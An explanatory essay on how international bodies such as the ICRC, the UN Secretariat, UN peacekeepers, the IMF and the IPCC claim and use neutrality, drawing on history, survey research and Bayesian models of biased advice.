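The ICRC reserves the right to publicly condemn a party for violations. Its guidelines, first adopted in 1981 and published in 2005, allow this if the violations are major and repeated, its delegates saw them or have reliable evidence of them, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims. The ICRC also weighs whether speaking publicly would endanger the people it is trying to help. In 2007 it condemned Myanmar's military government for abuses that included forcing detainees to work as army porters. By then the government had prevented the ICRC from visiting prisons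 on its usual terms for more than a year, so the ICRC had little access left to lose.

### The price of silence

On 14 October 1942, the ICRC made its most criticised decision when it shelved a public appeal on the treatment of civilians. It already knew a good deal about the deportation and murder of Europe's Jews. The appeal, drafted by its staff, was cautious and named neither Germany nor the Jews. Most of the committee's members had favoured issuing it, but Philipp Etter, a member who was also president of Switzerland that year, argued against it. Members feared that an appeal would achieve nothing and would endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war.

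ICRC delegates were visiting British, American and French prisoners in German camps, and Germany could have stopped the visits. But the ICRC had almost no access to the concentration camps, so its silence gained nothing for the people inside them. The decision to stay silent was also not purely humanitarian, since the Swiss government had its own reasons not to provoke Germany and the Swiss president was present when the decision was made. An appeal might well have saved nobody, but the ICRC's later leaders have called the silence a moral failure.

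Another generation of aid workers rejected the bargain during Nigeria's civil war of 1967 to 1970, when the government blockaded the breakaway region of Biafra and famine killed very many people. French doctors working there under the Red Cross, including Bernard Kouchner, had agreed not to speak publicly about what they saw. Back in France, they broke the agreement and accused the Nigerian government of genocide. In 1971 some of them joined a group of medical journalists to found Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which became known for speaking out about abuses its staff witness.

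MSF took some time to reach that position, and its first charter barred members from commenting publicly on events. Biafra was also a less clear case than the doctors believed. Most historians now doubt that the government was committing genocide, and Biafra's leaders had hired a public relations firm to spread the accusation. Aid workers who speak out during a war may be repeating one side's propaganda. They may also lose their access. In 1985 the Ethiopian government expelled MSF's French section after it denounced the forced resettlement of famine victims, while agencies that kept quiet continued distributing food.

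The ICRC has recently faced accusations of bias in two wars at once. Ukrainians objected when its president, Peter Maurer, shook hands with Russia's foreign minister in Moscow in March 2022, and their objections grew as it became clear that Russia was letting ICRC delegates see only a small share of its Ukrainian prisoners. That autumn, President Zelensky publicly criticised the ICRC for not getting into the prison at Olenivka, where an explosion had killed about fifty captured Ukrainians.

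During the war in Gaza, Israeli ministers accused the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) of abandoning the hostages whom Hamas and other groups had seized on 7 October 2023. Hamas did not let ICRC delegates visit them. When Israel's prime minister urged the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, to put public pressure on Hamas, she replied that this would only make Hamas less willing to cooperate. Palestinians and their supporters complained that the ICRC was too quiet about Israel, which had stopped its visits to Palestinian detainees. The ICRC did publicly call for those visits to resume.

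Criticism from both sides does not prove that an organisation is neutral, because both may be criticising it for being ineffective. In these wars the ICRC stayed neutral, but the parties withheld much of the cooperation it expected in return, and it had no means of punishing them. Its neutrality was still useful to them. When Israel and Hamas agreed to exchange captives, they needed someone to carry people across the lines. By its own count, the ICRC has helped transfer more than 3,400 Palestinian detainees from Israeli detention since October 2023, and it collected many of the released hostages.

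### Khrushchev's case against the neutral official

The ICRC can stay out of a war's political questions because nobody has asked it to settle them, but the UN Secretary-General often cannot. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to give military assistance to the government of the Congo, which had just become independent from Belgium. The Congolese army had mutinied, Belgian troops had returned, and the mining province of Katanga had seceded. In September the president, Joseph Kasavubu, and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each announced that he had dismissed the other. Hammarskjöld's instructions were to consult the government, but both men now claimed to lead it.

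The Soviet Union supported Lumumba and concluded that the UN was working against him. On 3 October, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the General Assembly why he wanted to abolish Hammarskjöld's post. According to the United Nations' record of its *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he divided the world into socialist, Western and neutral states, and said the socialist and neutral groups each had more than a billion people. He objected that one man was interpreting and carrying out UN decisions for all three groups, and said there had never been any saints on earth. Khrushchev admitted that the West would not trust a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and called this understandable, but he asked why socialist countries should then trust the West's candidate.

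He proposed an executive of three people, one for each group, which became known as the troika. When told that the three would block one another, he replied that they would have to find decisions that considered everyone's interests. He said one-sided decisions were unrealistic anyway, because the West could no longer impose them. He was especially worried about proposals for an international army, because they would make millions of lives depend on one man's conscience when each bloc had its own idea of ethics.

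### Hammarskjöld's reply

Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld started from this remark in his Oxford lecture of May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He thought it threatened the whole idea of an international secretariat, and he answered it by distinguishing two meanings of neutrality.

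Under the first meaning, an official never takes a position on a political question. The League of Nations ran its secretariat this way, following the British civil service. Officials did the preparatory work for decisions and carried them out, but did not suggest what to decide. Hammarskjöld pointed out that this works only if a higher authority is always able to decide, as ministers and parliament are in Britain. The UN's founders also gave their Secretary-General a larger role. Article 98 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council and the General Assembly assign him political tasks, and Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Council himself. An official with these duties will sometimes have to take a controversial position.

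Neutrality in the second sense means that no national interest or ideology influences the Secretary-General's position. Hammarskjöld thought this was both required and possible, and he described how it worked when his instructions were vague. Governments often agreed on a general text and then disagreed about what it meant in a particular case. Referring the question back to them would usually fail because of the same disagreement, and doing nothing would mean ignoring a valid instruction, so he had to decide. To limit the influence of his own opinions, he looked first to the Charter, international law and earlier UN decisions. He then consulted ambassadors in private and used advisory committees of the governments most involved.

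Officials would still have to use some personal judgement, and for that he relied on their integrity. They could have sympathies and ideals, as judges do, provided they watched for these and kept them out of their decisions. Two weeks later he told reporters that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

This is a good answer to the claim that neutral action is impossible. People with strong opinions do apply rules against their own side, and when an official bases his decisions on a text, others can check them against it. The members of Khrushchev's troika would not even have aimed to decide this way, since each would have represented a bloc. The troika would also have let any bloc obstruct a decision the UN had already made. The governments that wrote the Charter in 1945 had rejected a similar proposal for a group of separately elected deputies because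 they thought it would weaken the secretariat's independence.

The comparison with judges is weaker because judges usually have more detailed law to apply, they publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn them. Hammarskjöld's final safeguard was the official's own knowledge that he is free of bias, which no government can check. He also argued that when integrity brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of neutrality, but a biased official would meet opposition too.

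A rule that treats both sides the same can also favour one of them, as happened in the Congo. After Kasavubu and Lumumba dismissed each other, UN officials closed the main airports and the capital's radio station to both sides, hoping to prevent fighting. Kasavubu could still broadcast from the friendly city across the river, but Lumumba had lost his best means of rallying supporters. The officials could have foreseen this. Soldiers later captured Lumumba, and his enemies killed him in January 1961.

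Hammarskjöld showed that an official can act neutrally, but he gave a distrustful government little reason to believe he was doing so. The Soviet troika plan failed mainly because other governments believed he was neutral, or at least preferred him to a deadlocked committee. On the day of Khrushchev's speech, he told the Assembly that he would stay for the sake of the smaller states, which needed the UN more than the great powers did, and delegates gave him a long ovation. After he died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Soviet Union dropped the plan and accepted a single successor, U Thant, from neutral Burma.

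### Rwanda and the limits of equal treatment

UN peacekeeping developed around principles close to those of the ICRC. Lightly armed soldiers deployed with the consent of both sides, treated them equally, and fired only in self-defence. The mission that arrived in Rwanda in late 1993 had about 2,500 soldiers. Its job was to help a government dominated by the Hutu majority and a mainly Tutsi rebel army carry out a peace agreement.

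In January 1994 the force's Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, reported to New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi in the capital. He planned to seize the weapons. The UN's peacekeeping department told him that this exceeded his mandate and instructed him to take the information to Rwanda's president, although the militia involved belonged to the president's own party. The genocide began on 7 April. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary civilians murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. In the first weeks UN officials concentrated on arranging a ceasefire between the army and the rebels. Treating both sides equally made sense for that purpose, but it didn't help the civilians whom one side was trying to exterminate.

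The refusal in January fits Barnett and Finnemore's account of bureaucracies putting procedure before purpose, because secretariat officials made that decision themselves. The events of April fit Hawkins and colleagues' view that governments were to blame. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because American soldiers had died in Somalia three months before Dallaire's message and officials in New York knew that governments did not want another fight.

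In 2000 the Brahimi report, written by a UN panel under former Algerian foreign minister Lakhdar Brahimi, proposed a different principle, that peacekeepers should be impartial in the sense of being faithful to the Charter and their mandate, which does not require treating all parties equally at all times. It argued that if one side is plainly breaking an agreement or attacking civilians, equal treatment is ineffective at best and may amount to "complicity with evil". The panel wanted forces strong enough to act on this principle. Its reasoning is close to Hammarskjöld's, since both judged an official's conduct by the Charter rather than by how the parties reacted.

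Since the change, peacekeepers have had to judge who is at fault, and whoever they act against will call them partisan. They also still need the host government's consent. This makes it much easier to be tough on rebels than on the government, even when, as in Rwanda, the government's own forces lead the killing.

### Do people in Mali cooperate more under an impartial force?

The Brahimi panel assumed that people can tell impartial enforcement from favouritism and will respond to the difference. The political scientist William Nomikos tested this in Mali, where UN peacekeepers and French soldiers were both present from 2013. Many Malians believed that France, the former colonial power, favoured the Tuareg, a northern minority some of whom had fought for independence.

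*Individual Peace* by Nomikos describes an experiment in which 512 non-Tuareg residents of Bamako, Mali's capital, played a game in early 2016. Each received 1,000 West African francs, about a day's wage, and decided how much to send to a Tuareg man whose photograph they saw. The organisers would double the money and the Tuareg man would choose how much to return, so sending a lot paid off only if he could be trusted. One of the three conditions was a control with no enforcement. In the other two, participants heard that two peacekeepers in the building would fine anyone who gave too little. The peacekeepers were from the UN in one condition and French in the other.

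Participants sent an average of 601 francs with no enforcement, 797 when they expected a UN patrol, and 631 when they expected a French one. The difference between the French patrol and no enforcement was not statistically significant. Participants also predicted that their partner would return more under the UN (556 francs) than under the French (452), although this difference was only borderline significant. The UN's effect came from people with little trust to begin with. The prospect of a UN patrol raised the amount sent by 42 per cent among those who thought that at least half of all Tuareg shared separatist views, but made no reliable difference among the rest.

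Nomikos explains in *Research Design* that the game had no real peacekeepers or partner, partly for safety, and that most participants were men because few women were willing to leave their neighbourhoods to take part. In 2017 he therefore surveyed 874 Malians at home, describing a typical land dispute and asking whether it would turn violent. In the control group, 42 per cent thought violence likely, compared with 39 per cent of those who read that French peacekeepers had come across the dispute and 19 per cent of those who read that UN peacekeepers had.

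Nearly 80 per cent of the people Nomikos surveyed said that UN peacekeepers did not favour any ethnic group, while fewer than 40 per cent said this of French soldiers. People who read about the UN were also less likely to expect violence than those who read about the French, by 18 percentage points. Nomikos estimates that perceived impartiality accounted for about 4 of those points. The estimate is uncertain because he could assign people to read about the UN or France, but not to believe that either was impartial. It still suggests that perceived impartiality explained part of the UN's advantage, and that most of the advantage came from something else.

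In *Communal Peace*, Nomikos also examined whether peacekeeping reduced actual violence. He divided the land on either side of the border between Mali and Burkina Faso into squares of about 10 kilometres and compared them month by month. The estimated probability of communal violence was 0.15 in Mali, where the UN patrolled, and 0.32 in Burkina Faso, where it did not. He attributes the gap to peacekeeping, but the two sides also had different governments and armies. Nor can the comparison separate the effect of impartiality from that of the presence of troops.

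Nomikos examined the effect of perceived impartiality more directly by comparing Togolese and Senegalese UN peacekeepers in Mali's Mopti region. The Fulani, a minority group there, have influence in the national politics of Senegal but not of Togo, so he expected Malians to see the Senegalese as less impartial. An increase from zero to 500 Togolese soldiers was associated with a fall in the probability of communal violence from 14 per cent to 2 per cent. A similar increase in Senegalese soldiers was associated with no reliable change. In the Kidal region, where the Fulani matter less, he found no consistent difference between the contingents. His theory predicts this pattern, but the UN did not deploy the troops at random, and the contingents may differ in many ways besides their reputation.

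Local trust did not protect the mission from the government. Mali's military rulers demanded in June 2023 that the UN leave, and the mission closed at the end of that year.

### Whether a mixed staff looks fairer or more expert

Nationality also affects how people see UN officials. The UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main tests for hiring staff, but it also asks for recruitment from as many countries as possible. Hammarskjöld insisted that this second rule was about geography and did not entitle any ideology to a share of the posts. Governments have pressed the UN to hire more of their own nationals ever since. The UN has also sought regional balance on its scientific panel on AI.

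Badache (2022) conducted 46 interviews with diplomats, UN staff and human resources experts for *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations*. Interviewees thought a mixed staff made the Secretariat fairer and more expert. One expert said an organisation staffed from only five countries would look as if those five controlled it. A diplomat doubted that an office full of Scandinavians could understand the needs of Ethiopia or Latin America. Many also saw a mixed staff as democratic because it gives every member a part in running the organisation.

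Staff knew this and used it. One official in the UN's political department said colleagues meeting diplomats needed "to show the member states that we are impartial", and staff thought about the mix of nationalities they sent to such meetings. The Secretariat also calculates a target range of posts for each country, based 55 per cent on its budget contribution, 40 per cent on membership and 5 per cent on population. In 2018 this system covered only 3,107 of roughly 37,500 staff and counted junior and director posts equally. One manager told Badache that the targets had "absolutely no influence" on recruitment.

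A mixed staff could make the UN look fair without changing how it makes decisions, and Badache's interviews cannot rule this out. She asked people what justified the principle of geographical representation, which invited them to defend it. She also acknowledges that she could not separate diplomats' belief in a representative staff from their wish to see compatriots hired. Hiring for representation can also conflict with hiring for expertise. A study of the European Commission's recruitment from 1958 to 2015, which Badache discusses, found that competitions designed to recruit from new member states put less weight on specialist knowledge.

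## Why governments believe an adviser they think neutral

Badache's interviewees explained what makes a secretariat look fair, but they could not say how much looking fair adds to its influence. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, put that question to the officials who receive the advice. They wrote to the heads of policy units in ministries, central banks and public agencies in 121 countries. Each unit handled one of eight subjects in finance or agriculture, such as tax, public debt or biodiversity on farmland. The survey covered nine secretariats, including those of the IMF, the World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 38 per cent of the units replied and returned 362 questionnaires. Almost half of the respondents had worked on their subject for more than ten years.

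To separate expert authority from pressure and persuasion, Liese and colleagues asked officials how far their unit considered a secretariat's advice because it saw the secretariat as an expert whose advice needed no further examination. The officials answered on a seven-point scale. They answered separate questions about pressure, coercion and whether the advice suited their country's existing policy.

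The IMF had the highest average score. But officials disagreed widely about nearly every organisation, and an organisation could score well on one subject and poorly on another. The IMF, the World Bank and the OECD all had less authority on monetary policy than on the other financial subjects, perhaps because central banks employ many economists of their own.

### What went with high authority

Liese and colleagues then examined what distinguished the secretariats that officials deferred to. They measured impartiality by whether officials thought a secretariat represented some countries' interests more than others', and objectivity by whether they thought it favoured particular values or ideologies. They also asked officials how much the secretariat contributed to solving global problems, which they called its impact.

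Perceived impact mattered most. Officials who rated a secretariat's impact one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread) rated its authority 0.36 of a standard deviation higher, with the other factors held equal. The figure was 0.21 for advice that suited national policy, 0.14 for objectivity, and −0.05 for impartiality, which is too close to zero to be meaningful. Officials in countries with smaller economies, which can afford fewer experts, also deferred somewhat more.

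This contradicts what Barnett and Finnemore and many others had assumed. Liese and colleagues checked whether impartiality works indirectly, by making an organisation look effective, but the result did not change when they left impact out of the calculation. They also suspected that impartiality might matter only when advice is unwelcome, since an official then has to justify following it. They found no sign of this either, but only 94 ratings concerned unwelcome advice, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

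The finding about impact is less secure than its size suggests. The same person rated both impact and authority in the same questionnaire, and officials who already rely on the IMF may want to believe that it does good. Liese and colleagues asked about global impact partly to reduce this problem, because one ministry's deference can hardly affect the world economy. A statistical check found no sign that the answers echoed one another, though they acknowledge that the check has limits. According to the Global Governance Centre's *Why National Bureaucrats Consider IO Advise?* (2019), Liese also found that perceived expertise best explained whether ministries considered advice at all, followed by the advice's fit with national preferences.

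### Who thinks the IMF is impartial

*Birds of a feather?* (Heinzel, Richter and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, examined where a reputation for impartiality comes from. It used the answers of 169 officials who dealt with monetary policy, banking regulation, tax or public debt. Thirty per cent of them judged the IMF biased towards particular countries, and 35 per cent said so of the World Bank. In about 43 per cent of all the ratings, officials judged the organisation impartial, and in the rest they took neither view.

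Heinzel and colleagues found that officials did not consistently see more bias when their country had few votes for the size of its economy, few nationals on the staff, or a record of voting against the United States at the UN, though each might give a government reason to feel cheated. The staff result is some evidence against the belief, common among Badache's interviewees, that a representative secretariat looks fairer.

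Agreement about economics was a better predictor. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of fit between the organisation's advice and national policy raised the odds of an "impartial" verdict by 42 per cent, which would turn a 43 per cent chance into about 52 per cent. Officials might have seen the IMF's advice as a good fit because they already thought it fair, so Heinzel and colleagues also used two measures that do not depend on officials' opinions. Officials were more likely to call the two organisations impartial if their countries had freer markets, or if they had a graduate degree in economics from an American university. The evidence on degrees is weak because it comes from only 99 ratings.

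Heinzel and colleagues found that the fit between advice and policy made a large difference in finance ministries but no detectable difference in central banks. They suggest that central bankers treat a disagreement about economics as academic, while finance officials suspect that some government is behind it.

Together, the two studies suggest that officials often call an adviser impartial because they agree with it, and defer to it for other reasons. The IMF and the World Bank had their best reputation for impartiality on monetary policy, but less authority there than on the other financial subjects. But the studies cover ministry specialists, who know the organisations well and have ways of allowing for their faults. Liese and colleagues think impartiality may matter much more to other audiences.

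### How to weigh a biased source

A listener who knows an adviser's bias can allow for it, and may even learn more because of it. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed this with a model of political advice in *The value of biased information* (1985), the starting point for most later work on the subject.

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new disease is dangerous. Its prior is the probability it gives to danger before it hears any advice. The adviser then sends a signal, which here is either a warning or silence. The posterior is the probability the government should give to danger afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the three:

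P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

The upright bar means "given", so P(warning | danger) is the chance that the adviser warns when the disease is dangerous. P(warning) is the chance of a warning overall, from dangerous and safe diseases together:

P(warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) + P(warning | safe) × P(safe)

Suppose a government starts with a 0.30 belief that a new disease is dangerous, and a neutral adviser warns of 80 per cent of dangerous diseases and 20 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 new diseases, 300 are dangerous and the adviser warns of 240 of them. It also warns of 140 of the 700 safe ones. Of its 380 warnings, 240 are correct, so a warning should raise the government's belief to 240 ÷ 380, or 0.63. The adviser stays silent about the other 620 diseases, of which 60 are dangerous, so silence should lower the belief to 0.10.

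This adviser differs from one that is reluctant to give warnings, perhaps because it fears harming trade, and from one that warns at the slightest sign of trouble.

| Adviser | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Alarm-prone | 100% | 60% | 0.42 | 0 |

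The reluctant adviser's warning is the most persuasive because that adviser rarely warns without cause. Its silence is less reassuring because it misses half of the real dangers. The alarm-prone adviser's warning adds little, but its silence convinces the government that there is no danger. The government's belief changes considerably whether the neutral adviser warns or stays silent.

An adviser cannot raise alarm both when it gives a warning and when it does not. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the same point about car advertisements. If seeing an advertisement raises your opinion of the car, not seeing one should lower it, so that the average change is zero. The neutral adviser's figures fit this rule, because belief rises to 0.63 in 38 per cent of cases and falls to 0.10 in the other 62 per cent, for an average of 0.30, the starting level. Likewise,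 an arms inspector's all-clear is reassuring only if the inspector would have reported a violation.

Which adviser is most useful depends on what the government would do without advice. One government might close its borders only if it is at least 70 per cent sure of danger. A warning from the neutral adviser would raise its belief only to 63 per cent, so only a more reluctant adviser's warning could persuade it to close them. A very cautious government, which would keep its borders closed unless the chance of danger fell below 5 per cent, can learn something useful only from the alarm-prone adviser's silence. Each government does best with an adviser who shares its leaning. Calvert concluded that a rational leader should sometimes prefer sympathetic sources, a habit that psychologists had generally treated as an error.

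*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a certain kind of policy speaks against it, the leader has more reason to suspect a serious flaw in the plan than if a neutral adviser had objected. In the model in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader may accept a well-informed but biased adviser, and even drop a more loyal one to keep the first truthful, but gives up on the biased adviser once the bias becomes too great.

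The arithmetic also assumes that the government knows how often each adviser errs. A government that mistakes the alarm-prone adviser for a neutral one will put the probability at 0.63 after a warning, when it should put it at 0.42. Two governments with the same prior will draw different conclusions from the same warning if they disagree about the source. An organisation with almost 200 members therefore has a practical reason to want a reputation for neutrality. If its members all agreed on which way it leans, they could correct for that, but rivals seldom agree, as in Khrushchev's quarrel with Hammarskjöld.

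### The mediator who only wants peace

Calvert's model shows how a listener should treat an adviser whose habits are known. A mediator between two hostile governments, however, can choose what to tell each of them and may have good reasons to lie. Kydd (2003) modelled this problem in *Which Side Are You On?* using the theory of "cheap talk", meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up.

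In a simple version of the argument, one government is deciding how much to demand from another. It does not know whether its opponent would fight over a large demand or give way. A mediator knows and can tell the government. If the opponent would fight, an honest warning leads the government to demand less and prevents a war.

A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to warn a government every time that its opponent will fight over a large demand, because a small demand is always safer. The government can work out that it would hear the same warning whether or not the opponent would fight, so the warning should not change its estimate of the risk of war. It has no reason to believe the mediator because the mediator has no preference among peaceful settlements.

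A mediator who favours the government making the demand is more credible when it advises restraint. This mediator wants the government to gain as much as it can without a war, and would encourage a large demand if the opponent were bluffing. A mediator who favours the opponent would advise restraint in any case, so its warning is no more believable than one from a mediator who only wants peace.

Kydd cites the Falklands crisis of 1982 as a conflict that better information might have prevented, because Argentina would presumably not have started it had it known that Britain would fight. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, did tell Argentina's military rulers this, but they had reason to doubt the word of Britain's closest ally. Russia, by contrast, opposed NATO's bombing throughout the war over Kosovo. In June 1999 its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade with Finland's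 president, Martti Ahtisaari, to present terms for ending the war, and the Serbian leadership accepted them. This fits the theory, but NATO had been bombing for more than two months by then, and Chernomyrdin's presence also showed the Serbs that Russia would not rescue them.

Bias does not always help a mediator. A later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006), models two sides that would both gain from cooperating but each fear that the other will cheat. The mediator's task is to vouch for one side to the other. A mediator who only wants cooperation would vouch for anybody, and one who favours a side would vouch for that side. A mediator can be believed only if it has moderate views of its own about the issue and does not fear conflict too much.

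Kydd's result about trust applies to mediators who act once and have no commitment to honesty. A secretariat deals with the same governments year after year, and if they catch it in a lie, they will discount what it says next. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments are also credible because they risk more by deceiving the parties, since their own press is more likely to find out. A secretariat has no voters to answer to, but many governments and journalists read its reports.

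Kydd's unbiased mediator fails because it favours neither party but badly wants one of them to act in a particular way. Many international organisations are in this position. A health agency may treat every country alike and still want all of them to take precautions, which gives it a motive to exaggerate. Ministry officials may make a similar distinction. In the survey by Liese and colleagues, suspecting a secretariat of favouring certain countries had no measurable effect on deference, but suspecting it of favouring certain values or ideologies reduced deference. A finance ministry may think that the IMF is kinder to American allies and still trust its advice on how to run a tax office, because favouritism towards allies gives the IMF no reason to get that advice wrong.

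### Approval from a sceptical council

A council that votes on a government's plan also, in effect, advises everyone watching. Alexander Thompson's *Coercion through IOs* (2006) and Terrence Chapman's several articles and book *Securing Approval* (2011) use this idea to explain why powerful states ask the UN Security Council to endorse wars they could fight without its approval.

In Thompson's account, foreign leaders worry about a powerful state's intentions, and foreign publics, who know little about a distant crisis, wonder whether force is justified and what will follow. Going through the Security Council takes time and restricts the state's freedom of action somewhat, which suggests to other leaders that its aims are limited. Because the Council's members have such different interests, a plan they approve is unlikely to serve only one of them. Their approval therefore reassures people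 in other countries, which makes it easier for those countries' governments to help.

Chapman looked at how a body's membership affects what its approval tells the public. Approval from a body full of the proposing state's friends tells them little, because friends would approve almost anything. Approval from a body that includes the state's rivals tells them more, just as a warning does when it comes from an adviser who is reluctant to give one. By the same logic, a refusal should do much more damage when it comes from friends than from rivals, who are expected to refuse.

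The Gulf War fits this explanation best. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. The Soviet Union, long Iraq's main arms supplier, voted in favour. Egypt and Syria sent troops to fight alongside the Americans, which would have been much harder to explain at home if the war had looked purely American.

In 2003 the United States failed to win a Security Council resolution explicitly authorising its invasion of Iraq, and foreign publics overwhelmingly opposed the war. This is consistent with Chapman's account, in which a refusal from a sceptical body should not matter much but a refusal from allies should, because the opponents included France and Germany, both American allies. NATO's war over Kosovo is a clearer example of opposition in the Council doing little harm. NATO never put the bombing to a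 vote there because Russia and China were certain to oppose it, and most Western governments kept enough public support to continue. Sympathy for the Kosovo Albanians may explain that support as well as Chapman's account does.

In 2004 Chapman and Dan Reiter looked for a more general pattern in American opinion polls. A president's approval rating often jumps when the country enters an international confrontation, and they found that the jump was up to nine points larger when the Security Council supported the American position. Support from regional organisations, whose members are mostly friendlier to Washington, made no significant difference. The theory predicts this, but the Council has backed American force only a few times, and one of those was the Gulf War, when the president's rating rose exceptionally high for several reasons. The polls also covered Americans, not the foreign publics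 in Thompson's argument. Researchers have since tested the idea on voters in survey experiments.

Erik Voeten offered another explanation in 2005: people value the Council's approval as a sign that the major powers still agree on limits to the use of force, rather than as a judgement on whether a particular war is wise. Both explanations predict that approval will increase support, so polls can't easily show which is right. The information theory also requires voters to know which Council members are sceptical of the United States. Few could even name the ten temporary members, so they would have to learn this from journalists and politicians.

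Aid may also influence how members of the UN Security Council vote. Yemen lost most of its American aid after voting against the 1990 resolution authorising force against Iraq. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's aid from the United States rose by an average of 59 per cent when it took a temporary seat on the Council, and rose more in years when the Council had important business. A sceptic's approval is informative only if the sceptic could have refused without penalty, so publics that know about such deals should give the vote less weight.

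### Whether the IMF deserves its reputation

Governments can reward a vote with more than aid. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland asked whether the IMF, where the United States has the most votes, treats members of the Security Council more generously. A temporary Council seat makes a better test than friendliness to Washington. It lasts two years, often goes to a country because its turn has come within its region, and does little to change that country's economy. Friendly governments, by contrast, differ from others in many ways that affect whether they need a loan and how well they would use it.

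Three economists found that countries were more likely to be in an IMF lending programme while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, using data from 1951 to 2004. In a later study of up to 314 IMF arrangements between 1992 and 2008, they found that Council members received about 30 per cent fewer policy conditions. At the World Bank, members received more projects but not larger loans. Countries do not win seats at random, and some governments campaign hard for them, but diplomatic ambition is not an obvious reason for a lender to set fewer conditions.

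Forecasts are a closer test of technical neutrality than loans, because the IMF's member governments openly vote on lending but expect the staff to calculate a forecast. Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and Vreeland examined IMF forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005 and found that the IMF predicted lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. A low inflation forecast helps a government by making its policies look sound. The evidence is weaker than for Council seats, because countries that vote with the United States may also have economies that are harder to predict. The IMF also made overly low inflation forecasts for countries that owed it a lot of money. The researchers called this "defensive forecasting", because a gloomy forecast for a large borrower would suggest that the IMF's programme was failing.

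Heinzel and colleagues list further studies that found American or European influence on how much money the two organisations lend and how strictly they enforce their conditions. One of these, by Bessma Momani, describes how the United States obtained more lenient treatment from the IMF for Egypt's pro-Western government in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A Bocconi University article on research co-authored by Valentin Lang and Lukas Wellner reports that individual officials' own ideological leanings also affect the policies of international organisations, despite staff rules that require impartiality.

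The IMF therefore has a better reputation for impartiality than its record justifies, and more authority than that reputation would predict. Fewer than a third of the officials in the survey called it biased, and those who did were not consistently from governments with fewer votes or worse relations with Washington. A ministry that knew about the bias could correct for it, as Calvert's listener does, for instance by adding a little to the inflation forecast for a heavily indebted country. But economists had to compare several years of forecasts with outcomes to find the pattern, and officials who share the IMF's view of economics are the least likely to suspect a bias.

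## How the climate panel separates assessment from policy advice

Unlike the IMF, whose staff calculate their forecasts in private, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets every member government comment on its drafts and object to any sentence of its summaries. As an assessment body, it reviews existing research for governments and makes no rules. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, in three groups that cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation).

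### From outline to approved summary

An appendix to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) sets out the steps for producing a report. Experts first meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget, so they settle what questions the scientists will answer.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Governments also elect the scientists who lead each working group, and these scientists choose the authors from the nominees. They look for expertise and a balance of views, regions and sexes. For the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, they chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominations (Crippa and Bayer, 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*).

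The authors write a first draft from the published literature, and other experts usually have eight weeks to review it. Experts and governments then review a revised draft together. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and help the authors deal with the comments. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

At the end of an assessment, governments "accept" the full report, which often exceeds 1,000 pages, without going through its wording. They "approve" the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting that lasts about a week. Delegates propose changes, and the lead authors tell them whether the new wording still matches the chapters. Governments try to agree on every line. If one disagrees, the rules let it put its view on record, but the meeting can also delete the disputed passage.

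### What the authors may not write

*Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal with facts that bear on particular policies. People at the panel usually call this being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, authors may write that the scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C cut global emissions by 40 to 70 per cent between 2010 and 2050. They must not recommend that governments aim for 2°C or say which governments should make the cuts.

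The rule came out of a dispute over who should negotiate. Mahony explains in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that the mitigation group openly debated policy options for the first assessment in 1990. Several developing countries objected, because people from rich countries far outnumbered theirs on the panel. Governments set up a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty, and the panel increasingly described itself as a scientific body.

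Governments have never agreed on exactly where assessment ends and policy advice begins. The 1992 climate treaty commits them to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but does not define the word. The third assessment, in 2001, included a chart that became known as the "burning embers", whose colours deepened from white to red as the risks grew with temperature. The chart was meant to let governments decide for themselves how much risk was too much. A reviewer for the American government thought it came too close to prescribing policy. When the next assessment was being prepared, a German reviewer wanted it to say more about the 2°C limit that European politicians were discussing.

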